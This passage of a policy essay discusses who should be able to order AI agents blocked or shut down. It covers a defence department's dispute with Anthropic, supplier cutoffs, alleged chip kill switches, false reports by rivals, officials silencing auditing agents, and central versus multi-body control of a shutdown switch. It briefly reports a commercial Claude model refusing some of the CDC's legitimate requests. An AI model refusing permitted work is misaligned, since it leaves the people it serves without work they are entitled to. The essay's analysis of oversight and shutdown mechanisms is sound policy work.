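The narrower law already contained several safeguards that people propose for block orders. Before designating a supplier, the secretary had to consult other officials, decide in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and explain to Congress which alternatives the department had considered. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

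Lin found that the department had said there were no milder alternatives but showed no sign of having examined any. The letters to Congress didn't discuss any either. Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment instead of the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth publicly announced the result four days before he signed the determination.

Several people took part, but they all worked for Hegseth. A response network could repeat this mistake if it drew its seven authorisers from one ministry. Some of them should have employers that the minister can't dismiss or reward. Nobody with a commercial or political dispute with a company should prepare the case against it. The request should also list the milder measures that staff considered and why they rejected each.

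Governments should keep emergency orders separate from their purchasing decisions. Officials who dislike a supplier's terms can end the contract and buy elsewhere, but they should have to show a danger to other people before cutting off the supplier's other customers.

### When a supplier disables its customer

The department feared that Anthropic would use its position as a supplier against a customer. The evidence didn't support the fear of a remote shutdown in that case, because the department had its own installed copies. The furniture maker is more exposed to a shutdown, because its agents rely on a model that runs on the developer's servers.

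A supplier might cut off access to its AI model to win a price dispute or weaken a competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of coding software, had to Claude, with less than a week's notice. News organisations had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Companies are usually free to choose their customers, so this wasn't necessarily an abuse, but it hurt Windsurf's users, who had no part in the dispute.

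A supplier could also hide the fact that it was blocking a product. In 2023 security researchers in Poland reported finding code that stopped trains built by Newag after they had spent time in competitors' repair workshops. Newag denied responsibility. If the researchers are right, a commercial block looked like a breakdown to the train operators.

Some refusals are accidental. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no evidence that anyone had introduced the restrictions maliciously. A customer can't easily tell this kind of fault from a deliberate block unless the supplier has to give a reason.

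The furniture maker can ask for a contract that requires the developer to give 30 days' notice and written reasons before cutting off access, except when an agent is attacking someone. The exception needs limits, because a developer that wanted to drop a customer immediately could call the customer's agent dangerous. The contract could require the developer to send its evidence to the independent reviewer within a day of using the exception, and to restore access if the reviewer disagrees.

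### Nvidia and distrust of disabled chips

Fear of a hidden switch can do damage even if the switch doesn't exist. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, a less powerful AI chip Nvidia had designed for sale in China under US export rules. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and to experts who had said the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

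Nvidia denied that anyone could remotely access or control its chips. In a statement on August 5, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never contain kill switches. He compared them to the Clipper Chip and said that anything that lets one government in also lets hackers in. He accepted software that helps owners find or erase a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use it.

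Both sides had other interests, since Nvidia wanted to sell the chip and China wanted its companies to buy Chinese ones. But Reber's argument about hackers would hold even if Nvidia had nothing to sell, and any country that depends on foreign equipment could reasonably share China's concern. The chip licence proposed by CNAS would create an actual switch, which buyers would have reason to worry about.

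The most relevant bill in Congress is the Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers in May 2025. As introduced, it would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips covered by export controls, and exporters would have to report signs that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill wouldn't require a remote off switch, but it would have officials study further security mechanisms, so a foreign buyer might reasonably suspect that a switch would come later.

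A seller can't easily prove that a chip has no secret function. But it can publish the design of any location check, let outside engineers examine it, and give the chip's owner control over the check. A response network that wants foreign members would need to be equally open about its software.

### False reports from a competitor

Suppose a rival furniture maker wants the same timber as purchasing-07. If it can get the agent blocked during the week of the year's largest sale, it can buy the best stock. To get the agent blocked, it could send the response network false login records or complain about the agent's real but harmless behaviour.

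The incentive is easy to write down. Let *G* be the rival's gain from a false report, *c* the chance that somebody catches it, and *F* the penalty. The report pays when:

*G* > *c* × *F*

Suppose the rival would gain $200,000. If the chance of catching it is 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $2 million to remove the profit. Raising the chance to 50 per cent would cut the necessary penalty to $400,000. Better investigation may therefore be more practical than very large fines, which a small company couldn't pay.

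Copyright complaints provide the closest evidence of how people might abuse blocking orders. In the United States, a website normally removes material soon after receiving a complaint, because the law then protects it from being sued. In November 2023 Google sued two men, alleging that they had used dozens of accounts to file thousands of false complaints against more than 117,000 web addresses, mainly to remove competitors' pages from its search results. The owner of a page can object, but the law generally lets the website wait 10 to 14 business days before putting the material back, so a false complaint can take business from a competitor even if it is eventually rejected.

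The network should ask each person who makes a report to sign it, supply the original records and disclose any competing business. If a report leads to a block, the furniture maker should learn who made it, unless the reviewer agrees that naming the person would be dangerous. Competitors can also be members of the network, so a cloud company that sells its own purchasing agents shouldn't vote on whether to block another company's.

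Penalties should apply only to people who knew a report was false or didn't care whether it was. If the timber supplier could lose $400,000 for misreading a log, it might not report a real attack.

### Officials who block their own watchdogs

Suppose a city's auditor uses an agent to read every payment the city makes. The agent finds several contracts with companies owned by the mayor's relatives. It has opened thousands of files and copied some to the auditor's server, which is also what an agent stealing data would do. The mayor could report the auditor's agent as rogue and have a plausible case.

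This abuse differs from the others in its timing. Even a short block could succeed, because a mayor facing an election on Tuesday may need the agent to be silent only until Wednesday. The Ugandan government cut internet access and blocked social media during the country's elections in January 2026, according to Rosson and Anthonio, which made it harder for people to report what was happening at the polls.

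Human watchdogs have been dismissed too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. The administration argued that the president may remove such officials at will, but in September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. The judge declined to reinstate the inspectors because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again.

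Blocking an AI auditor could be easier than dismissing a human one. People who lose their jobs can still testify about what they found, while an agent's findings may be stored on a server that nobody else can access. If one agent does the checking that a hundred employees used to do, a single order would also stop all of that checking.

Officials should have no part in orders to block agents that monitor them. Public bodies could register their monitoring agents and name a judge or an auditor from another authority who must approve any block longer than 30 minutes. During a block, a second monitor run by a different operator should receive the same data, and a person should be able to read the data without an AI system.

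Registration gives a dishonest official a list of agents to attack. It should still be possible to block registered agents, as with companies' defensive agents. Registration should change who approves an order to block an agent, but a short hold should remain available in a real emergency.

### Does a central switch concentrate power?

Opponents of a central switch can argue that all these abuses become worse when one body controls it. Institutions increasingly depend on work done by AI agents, so whoever can stop any agent could weaken a newspaper, a bank or a political party without passing a law against it. Frazier's question about who would use the switch matters even if it is never used. The holder might rarely need to use it, because companies would avoid offending anyone who could halt their business.

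Supporters of a public switch reply that refusing to create one leaves private ones in place. A few developers already control the most capable closed models and can cut off customers worldwide. Voters didn't choose these companies' executives and can't remove them. Hegseth made this argument when he accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. It has some force even for people who reject what he did next, because a developer's restrictions can limit what an elected government can do.

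But if the government can order a developer to shut off an agent, the developer can still do so on its own, so the furniture maker could lose its agent because of a decision by either one. A law would reduce the developer's power only if it also restricted when the developer could cut off customers, for example through the notice periods described above.

Governments and developers also face different limits on their power. A customer who distrusts one developer can switch to another, though perhaps at considerable cost, but can't switch governments. Courts, however, can review a government's order under constitutional rules that mostly don't bind private companies. Leaving matters to developers is therefore safer the more good models customers can choose from, including ones they can run themselves.

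Spreading control over many organisations helps only if they are independent of one another. In Kurishita's design, a larger domain's policies generally override those of a smaller domain inside it, unless the smaller domain's are stricter. If the furniture maker's domain sat inside a cloud company's, the cloud company could order the agent blocked and the furniture maker couldn't overrule it. With three cloud companies hosting most of the world's agents, a system of thousands of domains might have only three decision-makers.

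### One authority, several, or a right to refuse

Suppose each body that might control block orders has a 5 per cent chance of wanting to abuse them and an 80 per cent chance of being reachable within ten minutes. One option is a single central authority. Another is to require agreement from two of three independent bodies, such as a government agency, a court and a panel that companies and civil-society groups elect. A third is to keep one authority but let companies refuse its orders if they give reasons.

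| | One central authority | Two of three independent bodies | One authority, with a right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that those in control could issue an abusive order | 5% | 0.7% | 5%, but the company could refuse it |
| Chance of a decision-maker being reachable in ten minutes | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Main protection | Courts, usually afterwards | One body can't act alone | The company knows its own agent |
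| Main weakness | Whoever captures it controls everything | One politician may appoint all three | A company behind an attack will also refuse |
| Best use | Short holds | Long blocks and full shutdowns | Disputed extensions |

On these figures, requiring agreement from any two of three bodies is safer than relying on one. Two of the three are also easier to reach than a single body, because the system still works when one is missing, but they would probably take longer to agree.

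A block order matters most when a company won't stop its own agent, so an unlimited right to refuse would defeat its purpose. But with no right to refuse, the furniture maker would depend on a court that might rule after the timber sale was over. A reasonable compromise is to require the company to obey a 30-minute hold and then let it object to any extension. The block would continue despite the objection, but it would lapse after 24 hours unless a second, independent body had read the company's reasons and approved the block. A full shutdown should require the second body's approval in advance.

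The right would also need protection from other government powers. Anthropic was free to refuse the department's terms, but a day after it publicly did so, the president and Hegseth moved to cut it off. In June the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, though nobody has shown that the two actions were connected. If officials can respond to a refusal by cancelling contracts or restricting exports, few companies will risk refusing. A law on block orders could forbid the government from penalising a company for an honest objection and require officials to prove that any later action against the company had another cause. Such a rule would be hard to enforce after the September ruling, in which the majority held that the government could lawfully exclude Anthropic for refusing a contract term.
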